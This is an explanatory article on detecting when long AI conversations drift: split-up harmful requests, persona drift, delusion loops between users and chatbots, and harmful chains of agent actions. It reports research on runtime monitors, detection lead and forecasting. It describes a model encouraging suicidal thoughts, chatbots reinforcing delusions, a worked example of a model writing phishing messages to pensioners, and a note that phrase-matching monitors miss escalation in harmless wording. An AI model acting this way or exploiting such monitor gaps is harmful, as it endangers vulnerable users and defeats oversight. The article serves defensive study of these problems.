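# Detecting the Turning Points Where a Long Conversation With an AI Begins to Drift Off Course

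## What does it mean for a conversation to drift, and what counts as catching it early?

A conversation with an AI system drifts when, over several turns, the exchange or the model's behaviour moves away from where it should be. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Drift matters for AI safety because a conversation can end in harm even if no single message looks dangerous. Shen, Wei and colleagues point out in *One Turn Too Late* (2026) that standard chat filters mostly assess one request or reply at a time. A runtime monitor scores a conversation as it happens and can raise an alarm. The practical question is whether the alarm comes early enough to change how the conversation ends.

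### What the model reads, and what a monitor can read

A large language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each from all the text before it. The model retains nothing between turns, so the application usually stores the transcript and resends all of it with every new message. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers building on Claude models always send the full history, except in a trial feature where Anthropic's servers hold the transcript for a short time. By turn 20, the input includes the model's nineteen earlier replies, and an odd reply at turn 6 can make further odd replies more likely.

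Very long chats are an exception. When the transcript no longer fits in the model's input, the application replaces the older part with a summary. In *The locked chat*, Claude user EshAlora (2026) counted at least six such replacements in a chat of over six thousand messages, after which the model had lost events from a few scenes earlier. A monitor that reads only the model's current input would miss those events too.

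A monitor can draw on the user's messages, the model's replies, and the model's activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. Only someone who runs the model can access the activations. The user's messages are attractive for early warning because they are available before the model answers, but Shen and colleagues argue that they cannot be enough. The same series of questions may be safe if the model answers in generalities and harmful if it supplies the working details, and a monitor that ignores the replies cannot tell these conversations apart.

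### Four kinds of drift

The best-studied kind of drift is a harmful request that a user spreads over innocent-looking turns. For example, a user might ask how banks usually word their security notices. A few turns later, the user asks for a sample notice that is warm in tone and slightly urgent, then pastes in the names and hobbies of forty pensioners and asks for a version for each.

Spreading a harmful request over several messages seems to work. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested three models on the same harmful goals, first in a single message and then through a simulated user who worked towards the goal step by step. The harm score rose from 0% to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.85% to 86.36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the gap may come from the choice of goals, since Guo and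 colleagues kept only those that break naturally into at least three stages, and a single reply has less room to cover them. The models are also small or older. Still, GPT-5-mini produced harmful content in conversations despite scoring zero on single messages.

In persona drift, the model leaves its usual character, which can happen even when the user intends nothing bad. Suppose a user working on a cover letter asks the model in passing what happens to it between messages. Over the next dozen turns, the questions grow more intimate and the replies more solemn. By turn 20, the model is writing as an ancient spirit and answers a question about medication in that voice.

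Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in the activations of three open models that tracks this movement. They recorded each model's average activations while it played a few hundred characters, such as a bard or a ghost, and compared them with its activations when behaving normally. The difference gave them the direction, and they could place every reply along it. The models stayed near their normal position during coding and how-to questions, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from its normal position and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

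A distressed or deluded user and an agreeable model can also reinforce each other. Say a user mentions that the same number keeps turning up on receipts, and the model calls this a striking observation. The user returns with a notebook of examples, and the model helps look for the pattern. A week later the user has stopped sleeping and believes the number is a message, and the model replies that few people would have noticed it.

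*Technological folie à deux* (2025) named this loop "bidirectional belief amplification". The best evidence for it outside simulations comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), in which Mehta, Moore and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from nineteen people, most or all of whom had gone through delusional episodes while using chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influences the other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. The largest influence over time was from the chatbot's delusional messages to its own later ones. After the chatbot endorsed a delusion, the odds that its next reply would do so too were about three times as high on average. Mehta and colleagues caution that these patterns over time do not prove causation. The sample is also small and drawn from people for whom things had gone wrong, which is where we would expect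 to find a loop if loops exist.

Toxicity filters do little against this kind of drift, because repeated emotional reinforcement can raise a user's distress without any toxic wording (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, 2025). Companies have begun to treat drift as a problem of whole conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, describes safety updates for risk that emerges over time. Much of the public attention to drift comes from individual cases. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyzes one of them, Allan Brooks's million-word exchange with ChatGPT.

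The remaining kind concerns agents, which are models that act through software tools as well as write text. Each step is permitted, but together the steps cause harm. In an invented example, an office agent is allowed to delete duplicate files, shorten how long the system keeps backups, and empty the recycle bin. Someone asks it to free up disk space, and it does all three. One of the files it deleted as a duplicate was the only current payroll file, and no copy remains.

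*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 agent tools, notes that some actions are harmful individually and others only in combination. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate a computer, defines harm in combination more precisely. A task qualifies only if a careful human reader would find the instruction and each screen harmless on their own, but would judge from them together that carrying out the task harms the person it is for. The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its lower levels grade single actions, for instance by whether anyone can undo them, but its top level applies only to a sequence of two or more completed harmful actions that grow worse from step to step.

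These kinds of drift overlap in practice. In the Llama conversation about suicide, the model drifted from its persona and also gave way to a distressed user.

### Losing accuracy is a separate problem

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks as a chat goes on, and some papers call this drift too. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) took tasks that models handled well in one message and revealed them piece by piece. Performance fell by 39% on average, largely because the models guessed at a full answer too soon and then stuck with it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) had three models keep track of budgets and inventories over 100 turns of constant difficulty. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, yet the replies stayed fairly coherent throughout, and none of the quality measures Şenol tried gave a reliable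 early warning. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* describes a more borderline case, "intent drift", in which every step of a long task looks correct while the whole moves away from what the user wanted.

Accuracy is worth treating separately because it has a different test and a different remedy. An inventory count is either right or wrong, and Şenol largely prevented the collapse by giving the model a verified summary of the current state instead of the transcript. Neither the test nor the remedy helps with the forty pensioners, because a perfectly accurate model would write their messages even better. The two problems overlap in agents, where a model that has lost track of which file is current can do real damage.

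### One conversation, four moments

The pensioner example, stretched over eight turns, shows the moments that matter for timing.

| Turn | What happens | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks how banks word security notices, and the model explains | |
| 2 | The user asks which phrases older customers find reassuring | |
| 3 | The model writes a sample notice for an invented bank | |
| 4 | The user wants readers not to check with their branch, and the model discusses the wording without asking why | Turning point |
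| 5 | The user asks how to make a notice feel personal, and the model answers in general terms | Alarm |
| 6 | The user pastes in forty names with hobbies, and the model tidies them into a table | |
| 7 | The model writes forty personal messages in the name of a real bank | Compliance point |
| 8 | The user asks for a follow-up reminder and gets it | |
| Days later | A recipient hands over account details and loses savings | Real-world harm |

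The turning point is the turn at which the likely outcome changes, whether or not harm is visible yet. Here it is turn 4, because the user could well be a bank employee up to turn 3, but fraud is more likely after that. The compliance point is the first turn at which the model's reply is judged harmful. Detection lead is the turn number of the compliance point minus that of the alarm. Here the compliance point is turn 7 and the alarm is turn 5, so the lead is 2. The detection lead measure comes from *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system for detecting attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.

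An alarm at turn 7 would have a lead of zero, and whether that is enough depends on when the monitor runs. If it scores the user's message before the model answers, or a draft reply before delivery, it can still stop the forty messages. Shen and colleagues treat a lead of zero as the ideal. Their monitor inspects each draft, and they count a block as timely only at the exact turn where delivery would complete what the user needs to do harm. They count a later block as a breach and an earlier one as premature, because blocking early cuts off a conversation that might have stayed harmless. If a monitor scores only finished replies, an alarm with a lead of zero comes after the user has received the messages. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence with one component of this type, which evaluates each reply after the model has issued it and acts on the result at the next turn. Such a component needs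 a lead of at least one turn to prevent the first harmful reply, although with less it may still limit what follows.

The compliance point is less solid than the arithmetic suggests, since somebody has to decide what counts as a harmful reply. Yan and colleagues used three automatic classifiers and required two to agree. Under that rule, their monitor had an average lead of 1.11 turns on their main test set. When a single classifier was enough, the lead was −1.53 turns, meaning the monitor was late on average. If every reply is harmless on its own and only the collection is dangerous, a judge who reads replies one at a time will never find a compliance point. Harm can also begin before the compliance point. The user with the receipts was losing sleep before the model had written anything that most judges would flag.

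### Thresholds, errors and trends

In the example, a monitor that sounds the alarm at turn 1 of every conversation would achieve a lead of six, but it would be useless because it would also flag every harmless conversation. A lead therefore has to be judged together with the monitor's errors. These are false alarms, which are alarms on harmless conversations, and missed cases, which are harmful conversations that never trigger an alarm. Most monitors produce a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the alarm goes off. Lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms and fewer missed cases but more false alarms.

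*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tested a monitor that looks for suspicious phrases on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. The monitor caught 534 attacks, missed 54 and flagged 121 harmless conversations, a false alarm rate of 1.2% per conversation. Some papers report the rate per turn instead. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would flag about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, if its errors on different turns were independent.

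AUROC measures how well the scores separate bad cases from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three harmful conversations score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not measure how early the scores are given, so a monitor that rates conversations only after they have ended can have an excellent AUROC without preventing any harm.

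A filter that applies these scores to one message at a time can miss a trend. In Corll's example, four messages in a row each score 0.5 against a threshold of 0.7, so none triggers the alarm. Averaging does not help, because twenty messages that score 0.5 have the same average as one. Corll's formula gives extra weight to the share of messages that look suspicious, and it scores the four-message conversation at 0.95.

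However, adding up weak signals only works if there are signals to add. The phrase-matching monitor caught none of the attacks in conversations that escalate in deliberately harmless language. It would probably miss the pensioner conversation too, since a request to tidy forty names into a table is suspicious at turn 6 only because of what the user asked for at turns 3 to 5.

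## Is there really a turning point, or only gradual movement?

In the cover-letter conversation, the model answers as itself at turn 5 and as an ancient spirit at turn 20. This change could have happened in at least three ways. The model might have switched abruptly at, say, turn 12. It might have moved a little further from its usual character at every turn. Or it might have matched the style of each new message without being influenced by its own earlier replies, so that its replies became strange because the user's messages did.

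The right monitor depends on whether the model switches abruptly, drifts slowly, or mostly reacts to the user's latest message. If it switches abruptly, a monitor has to detect some sign beforehand, or its alarm will come with the first bad reply or later. Slow drift is easier to catch because a monitor can add up small movements, though where it places the turning point is partly a matter of convention. If the model mostly reacts, the latest message is the best evidence and older turns add little, so early warning requires predicting what the user will write next.

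The evidence does not clearly favour either turning points or gradual movement. Most of it suggests that a reply depends heavily on the latest message and somewhat on recent turns, and that a change that looks sudden in the text may have built up gradually before it became visible.

### The case for an abrupt switch

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025) offers a formula for when a model's output tips from good to bad. It puts the cause in the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier words when the model chooses the next one, "spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". The same two physicists later extended the idea. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, start from three average activations: C for the conversation so far, B for a few sample phrases of desirable content, and D for a few of undesirable content.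 They then compute

x = C · (D − B)

The dot multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. With the invented lists C = (1, 2), B = (2, 0) and D = (0, 3), D − B is (−2, 3), so x is 1 × (−2) + 2 × 3 = 4. A positive x means the conversation lines up better with the undesirable phrases, and the formula predicts undesirable output at once. If x is negative, the model starts with desirable output, and a longer formula estimates how many sentences it will produce before the output turns undesirable, if it ever does.

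On questions such as whether the Earth is flat, the method correctly predicted in 19 of 21 cases whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. This is weak evidence about long chats, because the seven models were small and old, including GPT-2, and the switch happened within a single reply.

For long conversations, Johnson and Huo used the chat logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) compiled for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. These seem to be the same nineteen people's logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, so the results are not independent. Across 207,443 chatbot messages, the odds of an undesirable reply rose with the share of earlier content that was undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7) and after an undesirable user message (2.7). Conversation length made no detectable difference (1.04), which suggests that a monitor should not treat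 a long chat as a warning sign in itself. However, the analysis used message labels and no activations, and it shows only that bad content tends to persist, which would also be expected if the drift were gradual.

Gradual and abrupt change can also be the same process measured at two levels. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model has something like a belief about which character it is playing, and each new piece of text shifts that belief. Suppose the odds that the model will answer as a spirit start at 1 to 1,000, and each message triples them. The probability is 7% after four messages, 42% after six and 87% after eight. Although the odds grow steadily, a reader would notice almost nothing for four turns and then see a different character by turn 8. In experiments on five kinds of persona change, the probability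 followed this S-shaped curve as the number of examples in the model's input grew. If the account also holds for ordinary long chats, a monitor that can measure the underlying odds would give several turns' warning of a change that looks abrupt in the text.

### Movement along the Assistant Axis

The three models in which Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each played 275 characters, with five different instructions per character and the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 replies per character. Another model discarded the replies that did not fit the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining replies, at a layer about halfway through the network, and subtracted the result from the average for the model's normal voice:

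axis = mean activation as the Assistant − mean activation in character

A reply's position is its average activation projected onto this axis, with high values close to the model's normal character. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations away from the Assistant end, the models more readily gave themselves names and life stories. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical prose. Activation capping uses the same effect to counter drift by keeping the model within its normal range on the axis.

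The position was tracked through conversations in which a second model played the user. There were 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The models stayed in their normal range during coding and writing, but all three drifted in therapy-like and philosophical talk, whichever of three other models played the user.

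The published curves fall fairly smoothly, but they are averages over many conversations and cannot show the shape of any single one. If every conversation switched in one step, at a random turn between 1 and 15, the average would still fall in a nearly straight line. In the few individual conversations that Lu and colleagues describe, the position mostly declined over many turns, which fits gradual movement better than a sudden switch. However, they chose those conversations as case studies, and users in all the experiments were simulated or played by someone imitating a user at risk.

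A low position predicts harmful replies, but only loosely. In a separate experiment, the models took on one of the 275 roles, answered an unrelated question, and then received a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which means position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Replies close to the Assistant end very rarely led to harm. Further out, harm depended on the character. An angel and a demon lay about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. The role instruction also remained in the conversation, so the results may not apply to models that drift into a role without being told to play it.

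### Does the model have momentum?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well a user's message predicts the position of the reply that follows. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and fitted a regression from the embeddings to the position. The regression explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

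Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends most on the latest message and less on its previous position, but they add that the message itself depends on the context. By turn 12 of a therapy-like chat, people write things they wouldn't write at turn 1, so the latest message carries information about the whole conversation. A model whose position depended strongly on its previous one could therefore produce the same high R².

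A purely reactive model, one with no momentum, could produce both R² values, including the low one for changes, though the values don't prove that models are like that. Suppose a model's position is 10 after any coding question and −10 after any confession. A confession after a coding question moves it by −20, while a confession after another confession moves it by 0. The latest message therefore predicts the position perfectly but the change poorly.

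A better test keeps the message the same and varies what came before. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) first gave models series of similar questions and recorded whether each reply was a refusal, a false answer or sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user). They then added two probabilities: that a behaviour continues once it has appeared, and that it stays absent once it has been absent. If earlier replies have no effect, the sum is 1, as with a model that refuses 90% of requests whatever came before (0.9 + 0.1). The average over three open models was 1.31, and for refusals it was almost 1.6. In tests without refusals, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.99 and 1.40.

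Similar questions tend to get similar answers, so part of this persistence has nothing to do with memory. When Simhi and colleagues held the question fixed and varied only the preceding behaviour, the probabilities they report for Llama 3.1 8B add up to between 1.03 and 1.20. The comparison is rough because it covers one model and a smaller pool of questions, but it suggests that models have a modest tendency to continue their earlier behaviour. The previous turn had the most influence, and the turns two and three back had less. Most of the carryover disappeared when the questions switched between unrelated topics.

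Momentum may be stronger in emotional conversations, which Simhi and colleagues did not test. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. However, the comparison is with an average point in the logs, so these figures reflect both the chatbot's reactions to the user and the fact that some conversations are romantic throughout.

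If momentum is modest, a conversation should be able to recover after a turning point, as arguments between people sometimes do. This happened in at least one case. A user told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, which moved it far from its normal position, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and the position returned to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

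An alarm about the model's state can therefore go out of date within a few turns, while one about the user's purpose may stay valid for much longer. The fraudster in the pensioner example still wants the forty messages after asking three harmless questions about spreadsheets, even if the model is back in its usual character. A monitor that tracks only the model would miss that the user's purpose hasn't changed.

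### Where conversations settle

Drift may level off as a conversation continues. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token predictions diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their stable reference. In conversations of around ten turns, the divergence fluctuated around a fixed level. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as a + bD, where D is the current divergence. If b is negative, high values tend to fall, and the change is zero on average at a resting level of D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4, and reminders of the original goal lowered it to 17.6.

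Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force. But random fluctuation around a fixed average would also make b negative, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The result is therefore stronger evidence that drift levels off than it is that something pulls the model back. It also concerns how well a model sticks to a task, such as playing a customer who wants to book a flight, and may not apply to safety.

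In long coding sessions, drift seems to happen almost at the start. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 57 real sessions, most of them software work with an AI agent. At several points in each session, the researchers asked a copy of it an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They compared the answer with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. After real work, models were more likely to name a favourite than to deny having preferences. On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 3 for Assistant-like answers. Across all the sessions, the shift had already appeared by the first measurement, about a tenth of the way in, and it declined slightly afterwards.

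This qualifies the finding that coding keeps models in their usual character, though naming a favourite language poses little danger. The size of the shift also depended on which model judged the answers, and a panel of judges put it close to zero for the model tested on all 57 sessions. Newer models vary widely. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a large shift in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6. A monitor that learns what is normal from the first part of each session could miss a shift that comes this early.

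Models can also drift towards their default character. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer.

An attractor is a state that conversations settle into from different starting points. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began alike but ended with style and content typical of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended similarly.

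When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved two thirds. The best-known attractor, which Ko and Geiping also discuss, comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of conversations between two copies went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words.

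If conversations have attractors, a turning point can be defined precisely as the boundary beyond which a conversation heads for a different endpoint unless somebody intervenes. Ko and Geiping did not look for such boundaries, and most of the endpoints they found were stylistic. Their conversations also had no human who could change the subject or leave. Different models still seem likely to settle at different endpoints when they talk with people, so a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for another.

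### Pivotal moments

All these studies measure how a conversation has already moved. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) instead measures how much the expected outcome depends on what is said next, and defines a moment as pivotal when that dependence is strong. It studied text-message conversations between people in crisis and human counsellors.

Their method has two parts. One language model drafts ten replies that the counsellor might plausibly send. For each of them, a second model forecasts the probability of a bad outcome, in this case that the person leaves before the conversation is finished. The score is the variance of the ten forecasts:

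PIV = Var[P(outcome | conversation so far + possible reply)]

The following example uses four replies and invented forecasts.

| The person writes | Forecast risk after each possible reply | Average risk | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they are not sure what to do any more | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| That they have already tried everything | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |

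A monitor that raises an alarm when the average risk exceeds 0.8 would flag only the second message, when none of the likely replies makes much difference. The variance is higher at the first message, when a good reply could still help and a poor one could do damage. In the conversations Nguyen and colleagues examined, messages like the first tended to score high, and one like the second scored low. A low score does not mean that the person is safe, and someone who has tried everything may need help most urgently.

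Since nobody had labelled pivotal moments in advance, Nguyen and colleagues checked the score indirectly. Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to answer at high-scoring moments and 94.5 seconds at low-scoring ones, although their replies were not significantly longer. The forecast also changed more after high-scoring moments, for better or worse. When one of the researchers judged which moment in a pair was more pivotal, he or she picked the higher-scoring one in 16 of 20 pairs. These checks are encouraging but modest, and the forecasting model was right only 73% of the time.

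A pivotal moment is one where the likely outcome could change, and a turning point is one where it does, so a monitor can score a pivotal moment before the model replies. Turn 4 of the pensioner conversation was both, if asking the user why readers should not check with their branch would probably have ended the attempt. If the model had asked, the moment would still have been pivotal, but the conversation would not have turned towards fraud.

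Nguyen and colleagues suggest that AI systems could switch to a more capable model at pivotal moments. Detecting those moments depends on which replies are sampled. If a drifting model is almost certain to go along with the user, all ten sampled replies will do so too, and the variance will be close to zero even when a refusal would change the course of the conversation. A monitor for AI conversations would therefore also need to include replies that the model is unlikely to give, for instance by having a different model draft some of them.

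## What has forecasting human arguments taught about early warning?

The score for pivotal moments grew out of a longer line of research on online arguments between people, much of it from the same group at Cornell University. That research tries to predict, while a discussion is still civil, whether it will end in a personal attack, an outcome researchers call derailment. Derailment suits the study of early warning because attacks are fairly easy to recognise, and public forums hold thousands of real discussions, some of which ended in an attack and some of which did not.

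Predicting an attack is much harder than recognising one. *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) measured the gap with a small language model. The model classified 95.5% of Wikipedia discussions correctly with the last comment included, where any attack would be, and 65.4% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Clues in the opening exchange

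Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, built the first data set for this task from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so they used an automatic toxicity score to find likely cases and paid crowdworkers to check them. They kept a conversation if it began civilly and all three crowdworkers who read it agreed that it ended in a personal attack. They paired each of these with a conversation from the same talk page that had stayed civil. Without this matching, a model could do well just by learning which topics editors fight about most. The final set had 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each.

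For each pair, the model received only the first comment and first reply of both conversations, and had to pick the one that would derail. Openings that led to an attack had more direct questions and sentences beginning with "you", while the others had more thanks, greetings and hedges such as "I don't think". When the future attacker opened the conversation, the other person's reply also tended to contain more "you", as if pushing back.

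Predictions based on politeness cues and the type of opening were 61.6% accurate, and adding toxicity scores raised accuracy to 64.9%. Human volunteers, by majority vote of three, were right on 72 of 100 sampled pairs. The opening therefore helps somewhat to predict how a conversation ends, but even people misjudged more than a quarter of the pairs. A monitor's task is harder, because it has to judge a single conversation without a matching civil one for comparison.

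### A new forecast after every comment

A forecast based only on the opening exchange cannot account for what happens later. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, built a model called CRAFT that revises its forecast as each comment arrives. One neural network turns each comment into a list of numbers. A second combines these lists, in order, into a running summary of the conversation, and a final component converts the summary into a probability of derailment. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil expanded the Wikipedia data to 4,188 labelled conversations, but these were still too few to train the model from scratch, so they first trained the networks to write the next comment in a million unlabelled conversations. Without this pretraining, the forecasts were no better than guessing.

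A system monitoring a live conversation has to forecast an attack that could come in the next comment, in ten comments or never. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call this problem the unknown horizon. Some earlier systems avoided it by reading a fixed number of comments, and others by reading everything up to an attack whose position the researchers already knew. CRAFT estimates the probability of an attack after each comment and raises an alarm the first time that probability exceeds a threshold. The alarm counts as correct only if an attack follows. If there is no alarm by the end, the forecast is that the conversation stays civil.

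On the Wikipedia data, CRAFT correctly predicted the outcome of 66.5% of conversations. It flagged 77.1% of those that derailed, but also 44.1% of those that stayed civil. When it caught an attack, the first alarm came three comments ahead on average, and at least three hours ahead in more than half of these cases.

This would give less warning in a conversation with an AI. Three comments correspond to a detection lead of about a turn and a half, and the three hours would shrink because chatbots reply quickly. The test data also contained as many derailing conversations as civil ones. If only 5% derailed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 39 correct alarms and 419 false ones per 1,000 conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil acknowledge that real use would need a stricter threshold.

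### Attempts to look further ahead

CRAFT was trained on conversations that stopped just before the outcome, so it learned to predict whether the next comment would be an attack, but in use it has to predict whether any later comment will be one. In *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021) tried to close this gap by training BERT, an early language model, differently. They made several versions of each training conversation, each ending at a different one of its last few comments, labelled every version with the final outcome, and gave the shorter versions less weight.

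This worked on Wikipedia, where the share of warnings that came only at the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5%, while F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by half a point. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, accuracy fell to 56.5%. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute the drop to noisy data. In the Reddit set, a conversation counts as derailed if moderators removed its last comment for rudeness, but 31.9% of the conversations already contained toxic language before that comment. Cutting such a conversation into several versions multiplies the noise. A monitor for AI conversations could have a similar problem if its developers label every early turn of a harmful conversation as harmful. In the pensioner example, the first turns contain nothing harmful.

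Another way to forecast arguments is to generate possible continuations of a conversation. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan first trained Mistral 7B on forum conversations, because safety training makes ordinary chat models unlikely to write insults. They sampled five continuations of each conversation, ran a classifier on the conversation together with each continuation, and took the majority verdict. Accuracy on the Wikipedia data was 71.4%, compared with 64.5% when the same model classified the conversation directly.

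However, the input in this test always ended one comment before the outcome. With only the first two comments as input, accuracy was 54.5% with continuations and 56.0% without. With four comments, it was 62.5% with continuations and 61.9% without. The continuations therefore helped most when the input ended just before the outcome, which left little time for a warning.

### Scoring forecasts that change

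By 2025, research groups were testing their models so differently that the results were hard to compare. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models with the same procedure. On an enlarged Reddit data set, Google's Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate, at 71.0%, and CRAFT the least, at 62.8%. CRAFT gave the most advance warning, an average of 4.7 comments against Gemma's 3.9. But its false alarm rate per conversation was also higher, at 55.5% against 34.2%, so it may have warned earlier partly because it raised alarms more readily.

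These scores all treat the first alarm as final. If a quarrel cools down and the forecast drops back below the threshold, the conversation still counts as a false alarm. Tran and colleagues therefore added a measure of recovery, which means that a model raised an alarm at some point but its last forecast was below the threshold. A recovery is correct if the conversation stayed civil and incorrect if it derailed after all:

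Recovery = (correct recoveries − incorrect recoveries) / all conversations

A model's recovery score is the accuracy of its last forecast minus its accuracy under the first-alarm rule, so a positive score means the model does better if it can withdraw its alarms. Gemma recovered correctly in 8.4% of conversations and incorrectly in 6.6%, for a score of +1.8 percentage points. Mistral 7B was almost as accurate overall and scored +2.9. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better forecaster, since CRAFT scored highest (+4.9) probably in part because it had so many false alarms to recover from.

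Tran and colleagues also tested giving a model only the latest comment. Gemma's accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.0% to 68.7%, but its recovery score dropped from +1.8 to −4.7. Most of the evidence of danger was in the latest comment, much as the latest user message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis. The earlier comments mattered more for distinguishing a real improvement from a lull.

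### Deciding when to wait

Withdrawing an alarm doesn't help a moderator who has already stepped in. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, argue that the problem is triggering alarms on the estimated risk alone, which treats the conversation's future as fixed. The alarm goes off even if the next reply will probably calm things down. They propose separating the decision to alert from the risk estimate.

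To study how people decide when to raise an alarm, researchers asked nine volunteers to read Reddit conversations one comment at a time and either raise an alarm or reveal the next comment. In the second round, the volunteers' false alarm rate was 15.6% per conversation, compared with 36.2% for a forecaster based on Gemma. Accuracy was similar because the volunteers also missed more attacks. The forecaster's estimate of the probability of derailment averaged 0.61 when a volunteer raised an alarm and 0.72 when the forecaster did, so the volunteers were not simply waiting for more tension. That estimate fell right after 24% of the volunteers' alarms, compared with 61% of the forecaster's.

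Kim and colleagues infer that people anticipate when tension will subside. But part of the difference between the volunteers and the forecaster may be a statistical artefact, like the one that could explain the apparent restoring force in Dongre and colleagues' data. The forecaster raises alarms when its own estimate is unusually high, whereas the volunteers never saw that estimate.

The system that Kim and colleagues built works as follows:

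1. After each comment, the forecaster estimates the probability of derailment. Below the threshold, nothing happens.
2. Above the threshold, a second model writes ten possible next replies.
3. The forecaster scores the conversation again with each of these replies added. A reply counts as calm if the new estimate is no longer above the threshold.
4. If at least eight of the ten replies are calm, the system waits for the real next comment. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

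Two of their real examples show the rule succeeding and failing. In both, only the third comment took the estimate above the threshold.

| Comment | Stayed civil: estimate | Stayed civil: calm replies | Derailed: estimate | Derailed: calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.35 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.47 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 9 | 0.53 | 8 |

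In the first conversation, a question that looked hostile turned out to be sincere, so waiting avoided a false alarm. In the second, the next comment was milder but sarcastic, the quarrel resumed, and moderators removed the sixth comment. The estimate never crossed the threshold again, so the system never raised an alarm. When the system had to decide, both conversations had the same estimate and the same number of calm replies, so no setting of the rule could have distinguished them.

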